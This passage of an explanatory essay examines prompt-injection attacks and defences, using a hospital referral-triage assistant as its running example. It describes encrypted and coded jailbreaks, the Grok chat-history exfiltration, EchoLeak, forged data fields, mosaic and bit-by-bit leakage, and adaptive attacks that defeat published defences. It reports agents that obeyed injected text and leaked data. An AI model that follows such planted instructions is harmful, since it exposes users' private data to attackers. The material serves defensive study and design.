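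That reply is enough to show that no vendor can promise that a filter that uses little compute will protect whatever model a hospital puts behind it. But the theorem doesn't show that any particular model has the weakness. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes too far in concluding that the result should hold for any filter-based system.

The theorem limits only filters that can't see inside the model. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the paper, therefore draws too strong a conclusion when it says that the resources invested in safety must match or exceed those invested in capability. Anthropic's probe reads the model's activations and needs very little computation. Once a model has decrypted a request, the request affects those activations, so a probe at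 least has something to detect.

A hospital that rents its model can't use a probe, but with only 10,000 letters a day it could run a judge as large as the main model. This would remove the difference in computing power that the theorem depends on. However, a judge that can decode everything the main model can decode may also follow the instructions it decodes. The 2025 paper has further theorems showing that even a filter with more computing power than the model can be defeated, but they require a model that shares a secret with the attacker or has its own published encryption key, so somebody would have had to tamper with the model.

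Rewriting the letter may not remove a hidden request either. Ball and colleagues show that such a request can survive any kind of editing that a *watermark*, a hidden statistical mark in generated text, can survive. No known watermark survives every edit, so a thorough paraphrase might still destroy the request.

### Simple codes and the Grok attack

Many real models will decode a simple code if asked, though real models don't look for hidden puzzles on their own. Ball and colleagues sent 1,097 known jailbreak prompts through two small filters, first in plain English and then in five simple codes. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of the plain prompts and between 66% and 88% of the coded ones, depending on the code. ShieldGemma let through 79% of the plain prompts and between 78% and 92% of the coded ones. The Llama Guard result is more informative, because ShieldGemma missed about four out of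 five attacks even in plain English, which cryptography doesn't explain. Both results include every prompt that got past the filter, whether or not a model then decoded and obeyed it.

Quanta Magazine describes a related attack in which Jaiden Fairoze and others got coded requests past the filters of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Fairoze told the magazine that they "didn't really use any actual cryptography."

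Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026), published in August, describes an attack in which a user asked Grok to summarise a web page containing encrypted instructions. Grok wrote and ran a small program to decrypt the text, then followed the instructions and sent the user's chat data to an address the attacker controlled. The user did not have to click anything. OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026) lists names, locations and chat histories among the data at risk. Adversa AI, a security company, told xAI about the problem in June and could still reproduce the attack on 19 August. A version meant to get past Gemini's refusals had become much less successful over the summer.

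According to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), the researchers believe that filters miss such instructions because they scan the input as fixed text and don't decrypt it. This isn't an example of the theorem, because the page contained everything needed for decryption, which takes little computation. The model could read the instructions because it had a tool that the filter lacked. The decrypted text also came back to Grok as the output of its own program, so a filter that checked all tool output might have caught it.

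The hospital's assistant does not need to run programs. If it cannot run them, it cannot read strongly encrypted text, and the hospital can send staff any letter that contains a long run of meaningless characters. Simple codes are harder to exclude, because the model may decode them unaided. Foreign languages create the same difficulty if the detector was trained mainly on English text, so the hospital should check the detector in every language its referrers might use.

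### Harm spread over several inputs

An attacker can also get past a filter without disguising anything. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, describe *mosaic prompts*, in which someone obtains a forbidden result as a set of permitted pieces. If the result w consists of pieces e₁ to eₙ joined according to a plan S, then

w = S(e₁, e₂, … eₙ).

A filter that checks each piece separately never receives w or S. Ransomware, for example, locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Its individual functions can have legitimate uses, so a user could request them in separate conversations and assemble them afterwards.

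A system can leak any text even if it permits only two answers. The user tells the model to give one answer for 0 and the other for 1, then asks for the forbidden text one bit at a time. A user could slowly steal the hospital's prompt in the same way, through the four urgency labels.

Glukhov and colleagues also make a more abstract argument from Rice's theorem, which shows that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. Since a prompt can contain a program, no filter can always decide correctly whether following the prompt would produce something forbidden. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. A filter can also reject every program it can't analyse, though it will then reject some harmless ones. A hospital would lose almost nothing by doing this, because referral letters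 don't contain programs.

The mosaic argument is harder to answer, but it is also limited, because the attacker needs to know the plan and which pieces to ask for. Someone who requests a secret text letter by letter gains nothing, because they must already know the text to put the letters in order. Glukhov and colleagues point out that this protection weakens when the model's outputs go to a tool, because the tool may combine the pieces itself.

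A defender can also check inputs together. Anthropic's newer classifiers check each reply along with the conversation, and AdvGuard looks for clusters of related questions within a session. Neither approach connects pieces of a request that arrive through separate accounts. Glukhov and colleagues therefore recommend treating this as a computer security problem, with access controls and user monitoring, instead of relying on a better classifier.

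At the hospital, an attack might be split across several letters that the assistant reads together. A detector that screens each letter on arrival doesn't check the new letter in combination with the patient's earlier ones. The hospital can run the detector again on the assembled input, which takes little compute.

Inputs that look harmless individually can also combine to cause harm outside the model. A vandal might send 300 believable letters about invented patients, each asking for a routine appointment. No single letter would contain anything for a detector to flag, but together they could fill a clinic's schedule for weeks. Counting the bookings from each sender is more likely to expose this than reading the letters more carefully.

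### False data posing as trusted data

The most likely way to cheat the hospital is to lie in plain words, without codes or a series of letters. For example, a relative can write that a patient has a temperature of 39.4 when it is normal. A filter that flagged this sentence would also have to flag it in letters where it is true.

Some attacks fall between a plain lie and an injected instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) describes attacks that use text disguised as data from a trusted source. An agent typically receives an email as a record with labelled fields. The mail service fills in the sender's address, and the sender writes the body. If the body imitates the layout of a record, the model may mistake part of it for a second email from someone the user trusts.

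Let M be the model's response, I its instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the attacker's text. An ordinary injection succeeds when

M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I + A, T, U),

so that the model responds as if A were part of its instructions. The data attack succeeds when

M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I, T + A, U),

so that the model responds as if A came from the mail service. Most defences try only to keep A out of I. In tests on an agent running GPT-5.2, ordinary injections succeeded at most 0.7% of the time against the strongest defences, while data attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time.

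Choi and colleagues also demonstrated the attack on three commercial programming agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. They got the agents to treat a stranger's comment as advice from a project's maintainer. They also forged the record of a review that never took place, which led the agents to accept malicious code. The agents asked for the user's approval first, but they justified the action with the forged information, so a user would probably have agreed.

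Two defences made these attacks less successful in a simpler test, in which models answered questions about records and web pages. The first added random characters to the records' field names, or used random characters as identifiers on the web pages, so that an outsider couldn't imitate the labels. The second stripped quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted text. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2 against an attacker who didn't try to guess the random characters.

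| Defence | Attack success, records | Correct answers without attack, records | Attack success, web pages | Correct answers without attack, web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 84.8% | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| Random labels | 3.0% | 83.9% | 0.0% | 97.8% |
| Stripping characters | 3.0% | 67.9% | 8.3% | 68.3% |

Random labels did almost no harm. On web pages, they failed completely against an attacker who guessed them correctly, but six random letters and digits allow about two billion combinations. They work only where the data has labelled fields, not in ordinary prose.

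A sender might lay out part of a referral letter to look like a result from the hospital's own laboratory. Random labels on the genuine results would help the model to tell them from the imitation. A safer approach is to have an ordinary program fetch the results from the laboratory's system and ignore any in the letter.

### Lies that nothing in the text reveals

Labels can show where a statement came from but not whether it is true. Defences that check an agent's actions have a similar limit. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) describes a defence of the same name that checks whether an email or payment is going to a recipient named by the user or in a trusted data field. Under this defence, AgentDojo's standard attack never redirected an action to the attacker's target. However, its guarantee does not cover false content sent to a legitimate recipient.

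SPILLWAY does have a rule against one kind of false statement. It deletes any claim in the data that a payee's account has changed, along with the new account number. This is practical because the claim is specific and a user can confirm a real change by telephone. The hospital can't delete every claim that a wound is red. In triage, the right action always depends on the outside text, and *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 78 papers, found that existing defences neglect tasks of this kind.

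A model with good medical knowledge can catch some lies. A study in *The Lancet Digital Health* tested 20 models with 3.4 million prompts containing fabricated medical information, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center. Some of the prompts were real discharge summaries with one false recommendation added. In an example from HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026), a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus is advised to drink cold milk. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the models accepted errors more often in realistic doctors' notes than in social media conversations. This is a problem for a system that reads only doctors' letters, though larger models tended to be less susceptible.

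In Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a member of the research team calls for safeguards that check medical claims before a system presents them as fact. Such a check could catch the advice about cold milk, which conflicts with medical knowledge. It could also expose the counterfeit guidelines and meta-analyses that Lee and colleagues used in some of their injections, because a program can look up whether a publication exists. But a temperature of 39.4 in a man with an infected wound is plausible, and more medical knowledge would only make the model more likely to treat it as urgent. Nothing in the letter shows that the temperature is false, so detecting the error requires a thermometer reading.

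### Raising the attacker's cost

Defenders of filters can reply that no lock stops every burglar. On this view, a filter only has to make attacks cost more than they are worth. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review from September, concludes that existing defences partly reduce the risk of prompt injection but don't solve it, and partial reduction is all that this reply requires. If an attempt costs the attacker c, succeeds with probability p and is worth G when it succeeds, it pays only if

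pG > c.

A filter lowers p, and it raises c by forcing the attacker to spend time finding wording that works.

An input filter is often enough against untargeted attacks. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web came from a few dozen templates, and people who copy a template probably won't rewrite it for one hospital. A filter is also adequate when a successful attack does little harm and the operator can undo it.

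The argument is stronger if the defender learns quickly. *CAITLYN* (2026) combines filters for known attacks with a second system that watches for anomalies and writes new filters. The filters for known attacks remained vulnerable to new techniques, but the second system made those techniques much less successful in three test environments. The second system can respond only after something looks wrong, so the first few attacks may still succeed. Grok's users remained exposed for at least two months after xAI learned of the problem.

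Making an attack take more effort won't deter every attacker. A relative who believes that a patient will die waiting won't give up because the letter takes another evening to write. An injection filter also doesn't make it harder to tell a plain lie. A clinic that invents symptoms risks its reputation when a doctor examines the patient, but that risk comes from the examination and would exist without the filter.

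For a high-stakes system, the harm from one successful attack matters more than the average harm. Suppose the hospital receives 10 hostile letters a day, or 3,650 a year, and 1% get past the filter. If each moves one patient up the queue, about 37 people a year are seen too early and others wait longer. That is unfair and occasionally dangerous, but staff can correct many of these cases when they notice them.

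Now suppose a successful letter could copy every patient's records. The hospital couldn't undo the theft, and further successes would hardly make it worse. If attempts are independent and 1% of them succeed, at least one theft a year is practically certain. If only 0.01% succeed, the chance is about 31%. Reducing it to 1% would require a filter that misses no more than about one attack in 360,000. Anthropic's final system, which had the easier job of recognising requests about weapons, had one serious breach in 198,000 attempts.

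Successful attacks may also come in clusters, because an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse or share it. The hospital might go years without one and then suffer dozens in a week, so a quiet year would be poor evidence that the filter is good enough.

The hospital can reasonably rely on a filter, with staff checking flagged letters, to keep queue-jumping at a tolerable level. It shouldn't rely on one to protect other patients' records, which the assistant doesn't need in order to score a letter.

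## Limiting the damage when hostile input gets through

Some hostile letters will get past every filter, so the hospital has to limit what they can do. Even an attacker who completely controls the model's output can use only the tools and records that the hospital has connected to the model. If the model can't retrieve other patients' records, no wording in a letter can make it reveal them.

### Permissions in ordinary code

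The model should only propose actions, and an ordinary program should decide whether to carry them out. If the model writes "book patient 4417 for Tuesday at ten", the booking program can check that the letter is about patient 4417, that the slot is free and that the letter's urgency label allows such an early appointment. These conditions belong in code, like the bank chatbot's transfer limit, because an injected instruction might override them if they were in the wrapper prompt.

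*Least privilege* means giving each program only the access it needs. To score a letter, the assistant needs the letter, the triage rules and perhaps that patient's own test results. It doesn't need to search other records, cancel appointments or send emails. A developer can easily grant unneeded access by accident, such as by connecting the assistant to a calendar account that can change every appointment. The hospital should instead create an account that can only add bookings.

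Fixed limits stop individually permitted actions from adding up to something harmful. A clinic that refers 40 patients a month sends about two letters per working day. If the booking program accepts at most six bookings a day from each clinic and passes the rest to staff, the clinic will seldom reach the limit. But a vandal who sends 300 letters in that clinic's name gets six appointments on the first day instead of 300.

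A thief also needs a way to get data out, such as a web address. If the model writes a patient's name into an address and any program opens it, whoever runs the site receives the name. The hospital can prevent this by letting the assistant's server contact only a few necessary services, and by showing staff the model's text without clickable links or images.

### When approvers stop reading

Where fixed rules can't settle a decision, the hospital can require a person's approval. That works only if the person reads the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers supervised a programming agent. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when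 it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for replacing approvals with this classifier. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people with more to lose might read more carefully, but real users of Claude Code approve 97% of such requests. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, perhaps because a plan is easier to judge, though people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

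Sending users fewer approval requests doesn't necessarily help them block unwanted actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on each action individually. Another group first set a standing rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. This second group saw about 11 requests instead of 18, but the share of unwanted actions it blocked was 20 percentage points lower. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they usually approved the action when asked.

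Sometimes an approval request doesn't contain enough information for a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links user review to 105 of 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of those 105, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't explain what would happen to the files. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that judging an action may require facts that the action doesn't include. For example, "Book patient 4417 for Tuesday at ten" looks the same whether or not the letter that prompted it is honest.

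The hospital should therefore require human approval only for rare and serious steps, such as moving another patient's appointment, so that nobody has to approve dozens of requests in a row. Each request should show the original letter and which patients would be seen later as a result.

### One model plans and another reads

Some assistants need a wider range of actions because staff ask them for different things every day. For these, Willison proposed the *dual LLM pattern* in 2023 and describes it again in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A planner model decides which tools to use but never receives untrusted text, which is processed by a reader model that has no tools. An injected instruction can mislead the reader, but it can't add an action to the plan.

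Hostile input can still corrupt the data that the plan uses. Suppose a doctor asks the assistant to send Mr Hall's blood results to the GP named in a letter. The planner has the reader find the GP's email address. A hostile letter can make the reader return a thief's address, and the plan then sends the results there. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the reader has access to some private notes while drafting a reply to an email. The injection makes the reader quote the notes in the reply, which the plan then sends.

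CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, closes this gap by tracking where every value came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. The doctor's request would go through five steps:

1. The planner reads the request and the tool descriptions, then writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the letter, asks the reader for the GP's address, fetches the blood results and sends them.
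2. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, runs the plan. It stores the letter in a variable whose contents the planner never sees.
3. The reader receives the letter and returns a value in a set format, in this case an email address.
4. The interpreter attaches tags, called *capabilities*, to every value. They record the value's sources and who may read it. The address has the letter as its source, while the blood results have Mr Hall's doctors as their permitted readers.
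5. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs a *policy*, a short function that examines the proposed call and the tags. The thief isn't a permitted reader of the results, so the policy refuses.

When the program combines values, it also combines their tags. If z comes from x and y, then

sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y) and readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

A summary of two documents can therefore go only to people who may read both. In the example with the private notes, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proves that these tags keep the notes from the attacker no matter what the reader does. But the proof fails if the attacker can see the contents of refused messages, so an application should keep those contents out of its error reports.

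CaMeL checks each action only when the program reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. Their system converts the plan into a diagram of every path the program could take, then tests rules such as

on every path, always: cancel appointment ⇒ a doctor has approved it.

If a path breaks the rule, the planner gets that path back as an example and tries again. The diagram simplifies loops, so the check may reject some safe plans.

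### What CaMeL achieves and costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which one agent delegates work to several others. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate across five models from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, but the attacks were fixed in advance, and an adaptive attacker might do better. CaMeL's protection of the plan doesn't depend on how an attacker words the injection.

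In every attack that still succeeded, one agent had put untrusted text into its instructions to a second agent, whose planner then treated it as a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending untrusted values through a separate channel that the second planner can't access, and no attack succeeded after that.

They ran these tests without policies, so the results measure only how well CaMeL protects the plan. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded against an agent running on MiMo-v2.5 when the policies were switched off. Two attacks in another category also worked, because the user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions and the planner wrote a loop that did so. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the agent completed far fewer tasks.

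CaMeL makes an agent somewhat less useful even without policies, because the planner has to write its program before seeing any data and can't easily react to surprises. On a set of professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues measured an average drop of 21.6 percentage points in task completion, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. In a separate test reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. CaMeL also needs more computation, using 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent for the median task, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

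### Checking where a target came from

Two designs from 2026 let the agent read outside text and change its plan as it goes, but they check the targets of its actions, such as the recipient of an email or payment.

Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, begin with a fixed list of the tool inputs that could cause harm. For each task, a language model called the router reads only the user's request and other trusted information, and decides where each of these inputs may come from. There are three main possibilities: the request itself, a source that the user named and the platform has authenticated, or protected fields in the user's own records. As the agent works, an ordinary program labels the origin of everything it reads. Before a sensitive action, another program checks that the exact value appears in an accepted source. If A is the set of accepted kinds of source for an input, the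 program allows the value v only if

v appears whole in some text whose origin is in A.

The word "whole" stops an attacker from passing off evil.com because a trusted text mentions notevil.com.

Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often require a change of plan. With GPT-4o-mini, ROPE reduced attack success from 49.6% to 0.3%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 36.7% of its tasks with ROPE and 46.7% with no defence. With CaMeL, it completed none. But ROPE refuses some legitimate requests. When a user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill, ROPE refused the payment because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill, which an attacker could have written.

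SPILLWAY does not use the router and instead checks that the recipient came from the user or a trusted data field. Lim and colleagues observe that tools already return names and addresses in labelled fields, such as an email's sender, whereas injected instructions usually arrive in free text. If a target from a labelled field also appears in free text, SPILLWAY refuses that target unless a fixed rule covers it. A language model can reconsider some refusals, but never when the target was in text that SPILLWAY had removed as a suspected injection before the agent could read it.

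Lim and colleagues compared the two designs using three small models and four groups of AgentDojo tasks.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | 41.7% | 30.5% |
| ROPE | 39.5% | 34.5% | 0.5% |
| SPILLWAY | 52.2% | 47.4% | 0.0% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to ROPE, which used these small models as routers instead of Claude Opus 4.8, the stronger model its designers chose. With Opus as the router, ROPE came closer in a second comparison, but SPILLWAY still completed more tasks under attack. SPILLWAY also removes text that matches the template of AgentDojo's standard attack, which probably helps its agents complete tasks. This removal doesn't explain the zero attack success rate, because the target check kept the rate at zero without it on the model where Lim and colleagues tested this. Attacks written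 by a program trained through trial and error succeeded 0.6% of the time against SPILLWAY and 0.7% against ROPE.

Neither design fully protects the hospital's records. The clinic that sent a letter is a legitimate recipient of the reply, so a check on the recipient would allow an email to that clinic containing another patient's details. CaMeL's tags, which list who may read each piece of data, could block that email, and so could denying the assistant access to the other patient's record.

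### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. An outsider sent the employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email along with internal documents, and the instructions made it put confidential details into a web address in its answer. The employee's software automatically opened the address to load an image, sending the details to the attacker.

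The attack got past three defences. Microsoft's injection detector missed the email because the instructions in it seemed to be for a human reader. A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers missed links written in an alternative format. The software was supposed to load images only from approved sites, but one of the approved Microsoft services could fetch pages from elsewhere on request.

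All three defences relied on separating dangerous text or addresses from harmless ones, and each had a gap. A simpler way to stop the data loss would have been for the software never to open an address written by the model, and to display the answer as plain text so that the employee had no link to click. Plain text alone would have made Copilot less convenient, since employees want links to the documents it finds, but the application could have added those links itself from its own list of the documents it had retrieved.

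Reddy and Gujral also recommend keeping outside emails apart from internal documents. They suggest tagging outside text, but tags only make a model less likely to follow an injection. Copilot would have had nothing confidential to put in the address if the application had never combined outside emails and internal files in one request. Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three would have prevented this theft.

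Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before Aim Labs published it in June, and there was no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

### Four attacks in ten days

In July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within about ten days. The targets ranged from Anthropic's browser assistant, Claude for Chrome, to an agent's stored memory. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes the same flaw in each case. Once people give a model access to their email, calendar and memory, and the power to act, attackers can exploit its mistakes.

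The Claude for Chrome browser extension starts any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it didn't check that the click came from a person. Manifold Security showed that another extension could forge the click and make Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar, without needing to fool the model. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic had already restricted outside programs to these tasks in May, which limited the attacker's choices, but the tasks still had access to private data. By default, the user also had to approve the forged task, but in "Act without asking" mode it ran immediately.

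The hospital would be open to an attack like the forged click if its booking program accepted any request in the right format. It should accept requests only from the hospital's own scoring program, which can prove its identity with a credential that the model never sees. The attack on stored memory is a reason not to let the assistant remember anything from one letter to the next.

### The hospital assistant, redesigned

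The hospital's task is the same for every letter, so a developer can write the plan once in ordinary code. The hospital then needs only the reader from the dual LLM pattern, and it avoids most of CaMeL's drawbacks.

A receiving program checks which clinic sent the letter and matches the patient to the hospital's register, sending unclear matches to staff. It then fetches that patient's test results and starts a new model session containing only the wrapper prompt, that one letter and those results. The model has no tools, memory or internet access. It can return only one of the four urgency labels, as in the form that protects the wrapper's wording, and any other answer goes to staff.

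The booking program receives the label from the scoring program and the patient's identity from the receiving program. It picks the slot but can't move or cancel an existing appointment. The notice goes to the address in the hospital's register, never to one in the letter. Any explanation the model writes for staff appears as plain text.

For letter i, the label is

Lᵢ = M(W, letterᵢ, resultsᵢ),

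where M is the model and W the wrapper prompt. Letter j doesn't appear in this formula, so it can't change the label of letter i. The hospital would lose this property if it saved money by scoring 20 letters in one request, or if it asked the model which of two letters was more urgent. A hostile letter could then lower the scores of the others.

In this design, an injection that completely controls the model can only choose one of four labels for the patient the letter is about. It can't expose other patients' records because they are never in the model's input. Someone trying to flood the clinic with false bookings has to send a separate letter for each one, and soon reaches the daily limit. These protections still work if the wrapper prompt leaks or the detector misses the injection.

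### Why the score still needs clinical checks

None of these designs stops a sender from getting the wrong urgency label for a patient, whether through an injection or a false temperature. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists manipulated output among CaMeL's remaining gaps. Of the 51 attacks that succeeded against ROPE in its standard tests, 23 needed no harmful action, because the agent just recommended the attacker's hotel to the user. The hospital's urgency label is also a recommendation, and the booking program acts on it.

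A patient whose score is too high takes an early appointment from someone else. If one letter in 20 is truly urgent, the hospital has about 500 urgent patients a day, and ten successful queue-jumpers would take roughly 2% of the urgent appointments. Staff can catch many of them by examining patients on arrival. They shouldn't delay an apparently urgent appointment to investigate the letter, since most such letters are honest.

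A score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because a patient with sepsis may wait at home. Few senders would want this, but a vandal might forge a letter about a real patient, or a clinic might unknowingly copy hostile text into a referral. If the hospital receives two letters about the same patient, the booking program should keep the more severe label until a clinician has read both. It can also enforce a minimum label, whatever the model's output, when a dangerous result comes directly from the hospital's laboratory.

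A doctor seldom refers someone who needs only self-care, so a clinician should read every letter that gets that label. The hospital can check a random sample of the other letters rated below urgent. Reading 2% of some 9,500 letters a day would mean reading 190, which would take about nine and a half hours at three minutes each. The sample can reveal that the model is underrating a certain kind of patient, but it will miss 98% of isolated errors, so patients also need a telephone number for a nurse who can overrule the score if they get worse. The hospital would need these checks even if nobody attacked the system, because a model can misjudge an honest letter.

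## Testing the defences and responding to a leak

The limits on the hospital's assistant keep a hostile letter from doing much harm. The hospital still needs to know how often such a letter gets the wrong urgency label, and how much that depends on the wrapper staying secret. It can find out only by having people attack the system. Many published tests use attacks written in advance, but a defence that does very well on these can still fail against someone who keeps trying.

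### Why a fixed list overstates safety

A fixed list of test attacks contains attacks that worked against some earlier system. The makers of newer models and filters have usually seen them, and may have trained on them or on similar ones. A good score may therefore show only that the defence recognises familiar attacks, and an attacker who sees those fail will write a different one.

The result can be misleading, as it was for GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. AgentDojo's standard injection never worked on it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) also attacked it with a program that revised its injections after each failure. The program succeeded in 75% of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, and half of those successes took 58 attempts or fewer.

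The paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, and its 14 authors work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They point out that researchers made the same mistake with image classifiers. Leading conferences kept accepting defences against doctored pictures that other researchers then broke with variations on simple attacks.

### Twelve defences and four ways to attack them

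Nasr and colleagues assume that the developer chooses a defence first and the attacker then studies it with plenty of computing power. They tested 12 defences of four kinds.

Three of the defences rely on prompting. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after it, and RPO adds wording that a program has optimised to prevent jailbreaks. Another three rely on training. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train a model to ignore injections, and Circuit Breakers trains it to resist jailbreaks. Four more are detectors: ProtectAI, Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.

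The last two defences, Data Sentinel and MELON, depend on keeping a secret from the attacker. Data Sentinel is a known-answer test with a secret key. MELON runs an agent twice, replacing the user's request the second time with a hidden request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the tool results rather than the user's request.

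Every attack repeated one cycle, in which the attacker proposed a hostile text, scored the system's response, kept the most promising texts and used them to write better ones. The researchers ran this cycle in four ways:

- *Gradient* methods use the model's internal calculations to choose better tokens. The researchers consider them unreliable and used them only on RPO.
- *Reinforcement learning* trains an attacking model by rewarding it for texts that work.
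- *Search* keeps a pool of past attempts and has a language model write variations on them, with up to 800 queries per scenario.
- *Human red-teaming* took the form of a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants.

The table shows how the search attack performed against the eight defences the researchers tested on AgentDojo. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro for every defence except Meta-SecAlign, which is itself a model.

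| Defence | Kind | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training | 5% | 96% | 73% |
| ProtectAI | Detector | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | Detector | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 0% | 71% | 39% |
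| Model Armor | Detector | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% | 89% | 58% |

The other four defences did no better. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker had to get past the detector and switch the model from one sorting task to another. The model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. The successful text redefined the terms of the original task instead of telling the model to abandon it. A referral letter that redefined "urgent" would be a similar attack, and a detector that looks for commands could easily miss it.

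The papers that introduced most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. PIGuard and MELON also stopped the fixed attack completely in this test, so a hospital that looked only at that column would choose one of them. PIGuard resisted the adaptive attack best, but the agent completed barely half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it.

On GPT-5 Mini, spotlighting reduced the search attack's success from 75% to 47%, too large a difference over 80 scenarios to attribute to chance. Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that prompting defences offer no improvement over an undefended model is therefore slightly too strong.

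The 90% figures don't predict how often attacks on the hospital would succeed, because the program received a detector's confidence score after every attempt to get past it, whereas a clinic sees only an appointment date. But for the defended systems in the table, the median number of attempts before the first success was only between 14 and 46. A clinic that refers 40 patients a month sends that many letters in ten days to five weeks.

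In 29 scenarios that both attempted, the contestants as a group beat every defence and the search program beat 69%. The best individual beat 75%, though the two others who attempted all 29 did worse than the program. The comparison favours the group, because many people tried each scenario and the program ran only once. But the hospital also has many correspondents, and one successful attack may be enough.

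The contest also shows why a low average success rate can mislead. In one challenge, MELON reduced the share of successful submissions against a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%, but at least one attack still succeeded, and anyone who obtained its text could have reused it.

### Later tests with newer models

Studies from 2026 support the main finding, although the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is sometimes narrower. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested existing defences on two small open models, comparing the strongest fixed attack on each defence with the strongest adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive attacks. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. PIGuard, MELON and Meta-SecAlign were among the best defences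 against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks on them succeeded up to 50.0% of the time. Nasr's team mostly found higher success rates, perhaps because its attackers had larger budgets.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements of defences with more than 20,000 attacks by an adaptive attacker trying to extract secrets from a chatbot. Every arrangement that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The exception was an output filter written in ordinary code, which leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This supports the hospital's decision to let code control what leaves the system, but output filters can still fail, as those in the SaTML contest did.

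Newer models seem harder to attack. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) found that Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust of the models it tested. The model resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries, but only 66% at the full query budget. In a separate test on AgentDojo, an adaptive attacker with 25 queries succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash and the external defences that Google supplies with it. A year earlier, half of the successful searches against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro needed 13 queries or fewer. These two results can't measure progress exactly because the attacking programs were different.

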